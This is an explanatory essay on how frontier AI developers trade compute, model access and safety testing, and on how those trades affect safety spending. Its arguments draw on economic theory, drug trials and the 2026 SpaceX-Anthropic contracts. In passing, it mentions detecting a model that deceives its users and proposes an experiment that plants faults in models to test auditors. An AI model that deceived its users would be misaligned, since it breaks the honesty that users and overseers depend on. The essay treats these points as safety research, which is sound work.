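# Trade in compute, model access and safety services among AI developers, and its effect on safety investment

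## What AI developers could trade and why it might matter for safety

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, staff and investors, but they also do business with one another. A developer may rent computing power from a rival, pay to use a rival's model, or let a rival test its systems for dangerous behaviour. Each of these deals can change the costs and benefits to the developer of making its own systems safe. There is little direct evidence on the size or even the direction of that effect. The evidence consists of some large contracts, most of them from 2025 and 2026, and a few formal models, so much of the argument relies on studies of other industries.

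### The developers and their dealings

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of ability then available. Few companies qualify, and the main American ones are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All five signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With gaps that small, a few weeks of extra testing can use up a good part of a lead.

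AI developers' largest expense is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of the money goes to competitors. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity over terms that run into 2029, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that major cloud providers compete with it through their own models, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists among the main risks.

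Developers also sell model access, which lets other developers use their models. It ranges from ordinary paid use to the use of internal models, which a developer uses in its own work but has not released. Two business customers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Sellers can also refuse access. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortly before the launch of GPT-5. The essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* treats that decision as commercially sensible, because a company gains little from having the best model if its rivals can build with it too.

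Safety services are the testing, auditing, monitoring tools and safety training that one organisation supplies to another. Some suppliers are specialists, such as METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how fast the company is improving its models. Competitors can also supply these services, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they evaluated each other's released models. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) favours extending this exercise to incident reports, methods for controlling models and pooled compute. Demand for safety services should grow because companies that signed the White House accord agreed to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so it is uncertain how much they will buy.

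### What a developer gives up for safety

Safety investment means the money, compute and staff time that a developer spends on making AI systems less likely to cause harm. Outsiders can see very little of it. Anthropic began to publish some figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In one week of July, about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share was about 12 percent for the part of that research that AI systems drove. Anthropic calls both numbers conservative and points out that some safety research needs skilled people more than it needs chips. Both shares exclude compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of all the company's compute would be smaller. The total in money remains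 unknown because Anthropic's IPO prospectus gave no figure for safety research, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*.

A chip that runs safety tests this week cannot answer customers' requests or train a stronger model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models how a developer divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, the work that makes models more able. Taking extra safety compute from customers reduces services now. Taking it from capability research delays stronger models and the services they would have provided, but gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In Gan's illustrative scenario, shifting compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent,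 or from 25 to 14 percent. The starting risks are assumptions, not forecasts, but the results show why the trade can look lopsided to a company, which loses the sales itself while everyone shares the reduction in risk.

### Why a profit-seeking developer may spend too little

That imbalance is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim bears the harm, and the developer may bear none of it. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace to its source. Liability law or angry customers could make the developer bear part of the cost, but probably not all of it, especially after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company.

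The outsiders harmed by an AI incident can include rival developers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm. A developer that prevents an incident therefore also protects its competitors' business, but it cannot charge them for that protection.

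Competition adds a separate pressure, the fear of arriving second. An early OpenAI post on cooperation between companies gave a hypothetical example in which a company releases an image-recognition model before its engineers have finished testing it, because it fears that a competitor will reach the market first. Companies now describe their own position in similar terms. In 2026 Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new releases, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, asked the United States government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety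 slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

Statements like these may be partly self-serving, since blaming rivals excuses the company. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives them some independent support. Volunteers competed in a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Volunteers in a game differ greatly from a board of directors, but the result suggests that position in a race affects people's choices beyond their general taste for risk.

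Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate how much of developers' haste comes from the externality and how much from the contest. In his model, the danger in any month rises with the ability of AI models and how fast that ability grows, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later level of ability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be, so extra time is valuable. Yet three developers racing one another get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, while a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest would extend it to 69 months.

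Each developer in the model counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, and each also wants the commercial prize for arriving early. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period, by 0.083. Ordinary impatience and disregard for the others' share of the danger would together lead a developer to refuse the delay only if the reduction were below 0.0075, so the prize must account for the rest of the incentive to race. However, Gan assumed the racing speed in advance and set the strength of the contest to produce it. We can therefore conclude only that if developers are racing that fast, sharing the danger among three of them is too weak a reason to explain it.

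Safety can also help developers sell models, since businesses do not want ones that leak data or insult their customers. Anthropic states in its prospectus that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure systems. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to build products on it. Competition generally leads the product makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the company that sells access to the language model may spend too little, because the product makers keep part of the value that its safety work creates.

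Anthropic has also accepted a delay on its own. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and control of the model's behaviour. Its shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, so investors do not appear to have punished the delay. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the same close, and that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original schedule. One short delay counts against the strong version of the argument that developers underinvest in safety, in which no developer can risk any restraint, but it does not refute the argument as a whole.

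### Comparative advantage

If safety work reduces a developer's other output, the developer might get more of that work done by leaving some to whoever gives up the least output to do it. That party has a comparative advantage in safety work, which means it gives up less other output than a trading partner would to do the same amount. It does not need to be better at safety work than its partner.

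Two hypothetical developers, A and B, can each use a month's compute for capability, safety work or a proportional mix of the two. A can make 10 units of capability or 10 of safety work, while B can make 4 of capability or 8 of safety work. A is more productive at both, but it gives up one unit of capability for each unit of safety work. B gives up only half a unit, so it has the comparative advantage in safety.

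| How they use their compute | A makes (capability, safety) | B makes (capability, safety) | Total capability | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each splits it evenly | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 7 | 9 |
| B does only safety work, A puts 70 percent into capability | 7, 3 | 0, 8 | 7 | 11 |
| B does only safety work, A puts 90 percent into capability | 9, 1 | 0, 8 | 9 | 9 |

Specialisation produces two extra units from the same chips. Both companies will want the deal only if B receives between half a unit and one unit of capability for each unit of safety work it supplies. Suppose A makes 7 units of capability and 3 of safety work, and gives B 2 units of capability, perhaps as access to its model, in return for 3 units of safety work. A then has 5 units of capability and 6 of safety, and B has 2 of capability and 5 of safety. Each has as much capability as it would have had without trading, and one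 more unit of safety.

The deal in the table's last row is just as attractive to the companies. A produces 9 units of capability and 1 of safety work, then gives B 3 units of capability for 4 of safety work. This leaves A with 6 and 5 and B with 3 and 4, so each has an extra unit of capability and no more safety than it started with. Trade lets the pair do more with their compute, but they can take the gain as safety, capability or any mix of the two. If stronger models are more dangerous, as Gan assumes, the deal in the last row could leave the world worse off than no trade.

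A developer that fears losing the race has a reason to put whatever it saves on safety work into capability. Even if it put all the savings into more safety work, the benefit might be smaller than hoped while the race continues. In Gan's model of the race, requiring every developer to put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent, whereas a common rule on speed lowers it to about 4 percent. The example of A and B also assumes that B's safety work would protect A's systems as well as A's own work would, which is far from obvious.

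### Spillovers, free riding and control

Some of the benefit of one developer's research reaches other developers without payment, which is called a spillover. If developer A publishes a better way to detect a model that is deceiving its users, developer B can adopt it for free and make its own users safer. Free riding means spending less because others' spending already provides the benefit. B would be free riding if it then disbanded its own team working on the problem. Spillovers and free riding often occur together, which makes the net effect on safety hard to predict, since B may end up safer than before while spending less.

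Free riding on capability research could have the opposite effect. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes requiring developers to let rivals' researchers use their internal models, so that each developer would have less reason to pay for the next advance in AI coding tools and more reason to wait for someone else's. The author considers this a benefit because it would slow the race, but concedes that the rule would probably speed up progress at first by letting laggards back into the race.

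Trade can also raise or lower concentration, the extent to which a few firms hold a market. Economists often measure it with an index built from the firms' market shares. In the worked example, B stops building capability, so A's share of what the two build rises from five sevenths to all of it, and B depends on A for any capability it uses. But a small developer that can rent chips and buy expert testing may survive when it would otherwise have had to close or sell itself to a larger one.

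Three questions therefore need answers. The first is whether each kind of exchange raises or lowers developers' spending on safety, after accounting for how their rivals react. The second is whether it spreads control of the industry among more firms or concentrates it in fewer. Because there are few frontier developers and most of their dealings are recent, the third is how far findings about specialisation, auditing and joint research in other industries apply to AI, where a failure at one firm could harm people who are not customers of any AI firm.

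## What specialisation gains and where it stops

Developers A and B in the earlier example gained from trade because they began with different abilities. Two identical developers could also gain, because people and companies get better at work they do often. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with this point, and his best-known example is a pin factory in which one worker draws out the wire, another straightens it and another cuts it. A team that tested every developer's models would see more kinds of failure than a team that tested only one developer's, and it could spread the cost of its tools over more work.

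Few industries divide their work as finely as they could. Sometimes there are too few customers to keep a specialist busy, or specialists are too costly to coordinate. Firms also sometimes avoid specialising because they would then depend on a partner they could not replace. Most of the evidence on these limits comes from economic theory and older industries, so applying it to AI is an inference.

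### The size of the market

Smith argued that the size of the market limits the division of labour. Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, used this idea to explain which functions a company performs itself. He treated a company as a set of functions, such as storing materials, making parts and selling, each with its own costs. Some functions become cheaper per unit as volume grows. A company would save money by leaving such a function to a specialist that serves the whole industry. But if the industry buys too little for a specialist to survive, each company has to perform the function itself.

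When the industry grows, the first specialist has a monopoly, but it cannot charge customers more than the work would cost them in house. Later, other specialists enter and compete. Stigler therefore expected firms in young industries to do most of their own work and firms in growing industries to hand it over to specialists. Cotton mills first built and repaired machines in their own workshops, and machine-making later became a separate trade. Around 1860 a master gun-maker in Birmingham usually owned only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks and triggers from independent makers and sent them to a series of craftsmen for assembly. Stigler's statistics are weaker evidence than his examples. The share of American multi-factory companies in which one factory supplied another fell from 13 percent in 1919 to 10 percent in 1937, but he did not regard the figures as conclusive.

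Frontier AI is a young industry, and a service that only frontier developers need has only a handful of buyers. Suppose a testing firm spends 60 a year on staff and equipment, however many developers it serves, and each developer could run an acceptable version of the same tests itself for 15. Five developers would pay at most 75, so the firm can survive. Four would pay at most 60, which leaves no profit, and three would pay at most 45. Losing two of its five customers would therefore close the firm. A developer that would otherwise skip the tests may refuse to pay even 15 unless its customers, its insurers or the law require them. Compulsory testing would therefore help specialist firms survive, in addition to its direct effect on safety.

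If part of the testing firm's work is useful to the many companies that build products on AI models, sales to them could cover most of its fixed costs. Frontier developers would then be a small extra market. This works better for a general tool, such as software that records what a model does, than for a test of dangerous abilities that only the strongest models have.

A market large enough to support a specialist may still not get one. In *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, a formal version of Stigler's theory, coordination failures can keep companies from outsourcing work even when outsourcing would be efficient. For example, AI developers might each keep a testing team because no good supplier exists, while suppliers stay out because every developer already has a team. A large advance order from several developers could give a supplier reason to enter.

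### The cost of coordinating specialists

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy doubted that market size was usually what limited specialisation. If it were, they reasoned, the several pin factories in Smith's England would have had reason to merge and divide the work further. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992), they argued that specialists have to coordinate their work, and that the cost of doing so rises with their number.

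In their model, n people with the same natural ability share all the tasks needed to make a product, so each does 1/n of them. Output per person before coordination costs is B(H, n), where H stands for general knowledge. It rises with n because each person masters a narrower job. Coordination costs per person, C(n), rise with n too. The group wants the largest possible value of B(H, n) − C(n), and it finds it where

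∂B/∂n = ∂C/∂n.

At that point, a slightly larger group would raise each person's coordination costs by as much as it raises their output. For this to be the best size and not the worst, the extra benefit must fall relative to the extra cost as the group grows. If the extra benefit still exceeds the extra cost when everyone in the market has joined, only the size of the market limits specialisation, as Smith argued.

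A made-up case shows how much coordination costs can matter. Let output per person be 12√n and coordination costs per person be kn, where k is the cost each added specialist imposes. The condition becomes 6/√n = k, so the best number of specialists is (6/k)².

| Specialists | Output per person | Net output if k = 1 | Net output if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 9 | 36 | 27 | 18 |
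| 16 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| 36 | 72 | 36 | 0 |
| 64 | 96 | 32 | −32 |

Doubling the coordination cost cuts the best number of specialists from 36 to 9. The exact ratio depends on the formula, but a modest change in coordination cost can justify a large change in how finely an industry divides its work.

Becker and Murphy defined coordination costs broadly. People may shirk when they receive a small share of the result, mislead one another, or use their position to demand better terms. Trust and reliable courts reduce these costs. A "team" in their model can include a specialist and its customer at different firms, so the theory covers developers that buy safety tests as well as those that run their own. Competing developers probably face high coordination costs, since each has secrets to protect and reasons to doubt what the others report.

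The paper's example of children's doctors fits safety work well. A doctor who treated only one childhood disease would know more about it, but parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors. Most paediatricians in a city therefore treat a wide range of illnesses, while specialists handle cancers and liver diseases, which take much more knowledge to detect and treat. A developer whose model behaves oddly may likewise not know whether the cause lies in the training data, the reward the model learned from or the software around it, so it needs generalists to find the cause before it can use a narrow expert.

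In Becker and Murphy's model, by contrast, growth in general knowledge encourages specialisation because it raises the benefit of narrow skills. They point out that specialists probably made up no more than 15 percent of physicians in the nineteenth century but more than 75 percent of American physicians by the time they wrote. If safety research matures into a body of established methods, outsiders should be able to do more of it.

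They also criticised Stigler's account. A company can be the only supplier of one service while competing in a different market, so a service does not need to support a firm of its own. A frontier AI developer could therefore sell its testing tools to rivals while continuing to build models, even if the market were too small for an independent testing firm. The rivals would then depend on a competitor, which buyers often resist. Stigler used the example of a German coal cartel to explain why companies take work back in house. When the cartel raised its prices after 1893, steelmakers and other large customers, including Krupp, bought their own mines.

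### Hold-up

A specialist may also decline to invest because its customer could renegotiate the price afterwards. Suppose a safety firm would have to spend 60 to adapt a monitoring tool to one developer's models, and the adapted tool would be worth 100 to that developer and nothing to anyone else. The project would create a net gain of 40. But once the firm has spent the 60, it cannot get the money back, and the developer can reopen the price. If the two split the 100 evenly, the firm receives 50 and loses 10. It foresees this and does not invest. This problem, called hold-up, can occur without any dishonesty when the parties cannot fix the price by contract in advance.

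The two sides often cannot settle every term in advance, because neither knows what the work will involve. Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), emphasised that when circumstances change after signing, companies that have become tied to each other haggle over every change, which is itself costly. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in a 1986 paper on ownership, emphasised the investments that people never make because they expect to bargain from a weak position later. Both concerns apply to a monitoring tool for AI models. A developer may change its training method or replace the model within months, and a contract cannot list in advance every adjustment the tool will need.

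Small changes to the example would make the investment worthwhile. If the developer pays 20 in advance, the specialist expects 20 plus 50 and makes a profit of 10. An enforceable price between 60 and 100 would also work, as would a second customer. If the specialist could sell the adapted tool elsewhere for 40, it would refuse any lower offer. An even split of the remaining 60 would then bring its total to 70. Any outside value above 20 would make the investment profitable. Tools that work on several developers' models are therefore easier to finance, and shared technical standards could encourage safety investment even if they did not improve any single tool.

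The developer could instead buy the specialist, spend the 60 itself and keep the whole 100. But in Grossman and Hart's theory, whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Once the specialist's founders have sold their firm, they have less reason to put effort into ideas that someone else will control. On this theory, ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more. Buying a safety tester also ends its independence from the developer.

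The bargain also leaves out the public's interest. If the tool would also spare outsiders harm worth another 100, cancelling it would cost society 140, but the specialist would still compare 50 with 60. Hold-up adds to the externality described earlier, because the developer already undervalues the tool and the supplier cannot count on receiving even the value the developer does recognise.

The developer also faces a risk as a buyer. *The Market for Technology* (Arora and Gambardella, 2010), a review of research on licensing and contract research, describes how a supplier can gradually learn so much about a buyer's needs that no other supplier can take over. The buyer can also learn the supplier's methods and stop needing the supplier. An outside safety team that studies one model for a year could become either irreplaceable or no longer needed. Some companies keep their own research team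 partly to improve their bargaining position with suppliers, so they pay for some work twice.

### What companies in other industries contract out

Drug companies have faced a similar choice for decades. To prove to regulators that a drug works, they can coordinate a clinical trial with their own staff or hire a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for others. Azoulay (2004), in *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries*, studied 6,826 trials that 53 companies sponsored between 1995 and 1999. The share of trials contracted out rose from 7.7 to 22.9 percent over those years, but the companies were selective about which ones.

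Azoulay distinguished between producing data, such as checking patients' records against the forms sent to regulators, and producing knowledge, such as noticing why a trial has gone wrong. In one trial, staff made a discovery that nobody could have written into a contract beforehand. They saw that private clinics were enrolling patients much more slowly than university hospitals, and traced the delay to a required lung biopsy, which the private clinics had to send to an outside laboratory. The company replaced the biopsy with a special X-ray, and enrolment improved.

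No database records how much knowledge a trial requires, so Azoulay used the share of its sites that were academic medical centres as a rough measure, arguing that companies choose academic doctors when they expect to learn something new. Raising that share from its average of about 61 percent to 100 percent lowered the estimated probability of contracting out from 17.3 to 14.0 percent. The pattern held among trials within the same company, and even among trials of the same drug, so it is not explained by some companies being more interested in science in general. Cancer trials fit the same pattern. Among first-stage trials, which usually test a drug on humans for the first time, companies contracted out about 9 percent of those for cancer and 26 percent of the others.

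His interviews at six drug companies and seven contractors suggest a reason. Contractors moved staff between clients and rewarded them for speed and clean data, which managers can measure. Drug companies kept their own staff on one drug and based bonuses and promotions on managers' judgement, so an employee could be rewarded for spotting something unexpected. One manager complained that a contractor's staff were less likely to notice what was happening at the hospitals because their duties were defined line by line.

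An AI developer could apply the same division to safety. Running a fixed set of tests on each new version of a model resembles data production, and a contractor with strong incentives may do it faster and more cheaply. Searching for misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet resembles the biopsy. A contractor paid for each completed test has little reason to investigate a strange answer that the test doesn't cover. If developers bought only what they could measure, they could end up understanding their models less well despite doing more testing.

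The comparison has limits. Azoulay observed which trials companies contracted out, but did not measure whether contractors ran them better or worse. The academic share is an indirect measure, and his data exclude trials in which the contractor negotiated with the doctors. Contracting out was easier in some ways than it would be between AI developers, because the contractors did not sell drugs in competition with their clients and the contracts did not divide up intellectual property. Drug companies also remained legally responsible for the integrity of the trials they contracted out.

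Large companies have also moved away from doing their own science. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, linked about 452,000 scientific articles to more than 4,000 listed American companies between 1980 and 2006. The average number of articles per publishing company fell by about 60 percent, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new companies that published little. But companies already publishing in the early 1980s also cut their output, by about 25 percent per decade, and the fall was concentrated in the most prestigious journals and the most cited articles.

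Arora and colleagues found that stock-market investors and corporate buyers came to place less value on a company's publication record, while the value they placed on patents held up. This suggests that secrecy alone does not explain why companies published fewer articles. Companies' patents cited scientific articles at least as often as before, so industry still used science but seems to have become less willing to produce it. One explanation is a division of labour in which universities do research, small firms turn it into inventions, and large firms develop and sell the products. Arora and colleagues discuss this explanation but do not test it against others, such as foreign competition and pressure for quick profits.

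This division of labour needs someone to pay for the science, and in the United States the government and universities pay for much of it. If AI developers left general safety research to others in the same way, the research could improve or there could be less of it, depending on whether governments, charities or customers replaced the developers' money. The outcome would be worst if each developer expected some other organisation to do the work.

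Buying a specialist may not preserve its research either. Arora and colleagues followed the scientists of acquired companies for three years before and after the purchase. The scientists' publications did not fall after deals made between 1985 and 1996, but after deals made between 1997 and 2004 they fell by about a third of the sample average, while patenting did not change. A developer that bought a safety firm to avoid hold-up might similarly move the firm's researchers to work on the developer's own products. That could make those products safer but leave everyone else with fewer published findings.

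Companies can buy finished technology as well as research. Arora, Fosfuri and Gambardella (2001), in *Markets for Technology and Their Implications for Corporate Strategy*, point out that these markets let a company license technology it would otherwise have to develop, or sell its own to others. Arora and Gambardella report the three economists' estimate that worldwide trade in technology was about $35–50 billion a year in the mid-1990s, and give their own rough estimate of about $100 billion for 2002. These figures rest on surveys and on assumptions about what counts as technology. They show that large technology markets can exist, but not that rivals trade freely in them. American companies received $37.4 billion from abroad in 2007 for the use of industrial processes, but only about a fifth of it came from unaffiliated companies.

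A company that licenses technology to a close rival earns a fee but loses some sales. BP Chemicals had a strong process for making acetic acid and licensed it mainly in markets that it could not otherwise enter. In polyethylene, where it had less than 2 percent of the market, it licensed aggressively. It first tried to hold back in Western Europe, where it owned substantial capacity, but gave up because other companies were supplying the technology there anyway. An AI developer whose customers chose its models for their safety would probably weigh the fee from licensing a safety tool against lost sales in the same way. It would have more reason to share a tool that prevents accidents that the public would blame on the whole industry.

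Buying technology rarely replaces a company's own research entirely. Most of the studies that Arora and Gambardella review find that the two go together. Bruno Cassiman and Reinhilde Veugelers, for example, found this among Belgian companies, especially those that did basic research. A buyer needs experts to judge the technology and make it work. This implies a limit to how far AI developers can specialise, because a company with no safety researchers of its own would struggle to tell whether an evaluation was good or merely reassuring.

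### A developer that does only safety work

A 2026 proposal goes much further. Its author wants a frontier developer to shut down and announce that it does not know how to make its technology safe, in the hope of pushing governments to act. Alternatively, the company could stop building frontier models and spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money ran out. The author acknowledges that some people think safety researchers need their own frontier model to study, but argues that many kinds of research do not require one. Researchers can use existing models, and the company could make deals with other developers for access to their latest ones.

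The potential gain is large. Anthropic put about 6 percent of its research compute into safety in the week it reported. A company that moved from 6 to 100 percent would have more than sixteen times as much compute for safety if its research budget stayed the same. The budget would probably shrink, because model sales help pay for the compute and rivals would soon offer better models. But even if the budget fell by three quarters, the company would have about four times as much compute for safety as before.

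Whether the company could obtain the models is harder to say. Evidence from licensing is mildly encouraging, since companies are more willing to sell technology to a buyer that does not compete with them. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access while the two were competing to sell coding tools, and competition would be a weaker motive for cutting off a company that had left the market. A company with no models to sell would also have less reason to withhold its safety tools. Suppliers would still worry that it might publish embarrassing findings, leak their methods or start building models again.

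Hold-up would be a more serious problem. The safety company would have to spend heavily on learning how another developer's models work, and that developer could later raise the price of access, restrict it or end it. The company would have few alternatives, because only a handful of developers build frontier models, and it would no longer have one of its own to offer in exchange. Long contracts with several developers would reduce the risk, especially if they guaranteed access to each new model before release and barred developers from cancelling because of an unwelcome result.

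The main objection to the proposal is that safety work may depend too closely on capability work for a company to separate them. Stigler recognised that some functions are linked in this way. A steel mill, for example, saves fuel by processing ingots while they are still hot, so each step costs less when the previous one is done nearby. Other functions interfere with each other because they compete for managers' attention. Stigler noted that in 1911, Lancashire cotton firms that only spun averaged about 68,000 spindles, while those that also wove averaged about 48,000. Weaving showed the opposite pattern, so he did not draw a general rule.

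Some safety research is hard to separate from developing the model. The people who train a model know which shortcuts they took and where it behaved strangely. A safety team can use their records, including the training data and earlier versions of the model, to find out when a fault first appeared. The team may also need to examine the model's internals (the numbers that determine its behaviour and the activity they produce as it runs) or train a new version to test a remedy. A customer who can only send questions and read answers can do none of this. However, keeping safety and capability work together also has a drawback, because they compete for the same chips and researchers.

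Part of the objection is about access rather than where people work, and a contract could in principle give outsiders the internals, the data and time with the engineers. If that were enough, a separate safety company would be feasible, but it would need much deeper agreements than ordinary paid use. But if the useful knowledge is the habits and half-formed suspicions that staff pick up while building a model, no contract could transfer it fully, and the company would become less skilled as the experience of its former model-builders went out of date.

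An experiment could separate these possibilities. Several developers could plant known faults in a set of models and ask teams of similar ability to find them. Some teams would only be able to use the models in the ordinary way, some would also have the internals and training records, and some would be the developers' own staff. The case for keeping safety work inside a frontier developer would be much weaker if outsiders with full access found as many faults as the staff did, and stronger if a gap persisted. The teams would also have to look for faults that nobody had planted, because a test limited to known faults would favour the routine work that drug companies already contract out.

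Researchers could also follow safety staff who leave frontier developers for independent organisations, much as Arora and colleagues followed scientists through acquisitions. They could compare how many of the staff's findings developers adopt before and after the move. This would be more useful than counting papers, which could increase simply because the new employer allows more publishing. People who choose to leave may differ from those who stay, so the sudden closure or spin-off of a whole team would give better evidence than individual departures. The comparison would have to run for several years, since staff who left recently would still draw on what they learned while building models.

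## Renting compute from a competitor

A developer that runs short of chips can build a data centre, which usually takes years, or rent capacity from another company. Few companies have a hundred thousand AI chips to spare, and several of those that do also build models. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and competes with all of them. Google also rents chips from SpaceX, although it sells computing on a very large scale itself.

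Outsiders know a good deal about these contracts because SpaceX and Anthropic both filed prospectuses in 2026 to sell shares to the public. The filings are strong evidence on prices and cancellation terms, but much weaker evidence on how a buyer uses the chips, including how much safety work it runs on them.

### The SpaceX deal

By the spring of 2026 the popularity of Claude Code had left Anthropic so short of compute that its services often failed. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk at xAI's offices in late March to arrange a rental. xAI had merged with SpaceX the month before. Amodei also called Meta's AI chief to ask for capacity. Meta debated the request and decided against it for the time being.

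In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, published on May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. The site has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for most paying subscribers the same day.

SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its prospectus. Under the terms reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026, and either party can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure. By then the deal also covered part of Colossus 2, a newer site. According to Robonomics's *SpaceX*, SpaceX later put the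 total at about 325,000 chips. If every chip ran all month, Anthropic would be paying about $5.30 per chip per hour.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the deal's value over its full term, which Anthropic would pay only if neither side left early. Musk said SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He described a 180-day lease, after which either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

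The two companies have since enlarged the deal and moved the exit dates. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December 2026. The $120.5 billion in Anthropic's prospectus is the most it could pay through 2029. Neither side can give notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so the earliest the rentals could stop is between April and June 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) found no report of a cancellation by mid-November. Musk had said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

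Either company could hurt the other by ending the rental. When the rent was still $1.25 billion a month, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion, or roughly two and a half to four months' rent. SpaceX earned 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

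The clause gives both sides the same right, but which side benefits more depends on the supply of chips. While chips are scarce, SpaceX could probably find another tenant sooner than Anthropic could find another few hundred thousand chips. In a glut, Anthropic could threaten to leave and ask for a lower price. This is another hold-up problem, but here either company could be under pressure.

Google made a similar agreement with SpaceX around the start of June. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, puts it at $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, with the same 90-day exit after an initial period. That is about $11.50 per chip per hour, more than twice what Anthropic was paying. Alderson suspects that Google is renting a newer and faster type of chip, so the higher price does not necessarily mean it got a worse deal.

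### Who bears the risk and who can cut off supply

Anthropic's contracts with its older suppliers work very differently. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's own AI chips. *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate* (Chivers, 2025) put the cost at perhaps $35 billion. A year later, Anthropic's commitment to Google had more than tripled. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimum sums that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity.

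| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 (SpaceX has the same right) |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to correct it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it |
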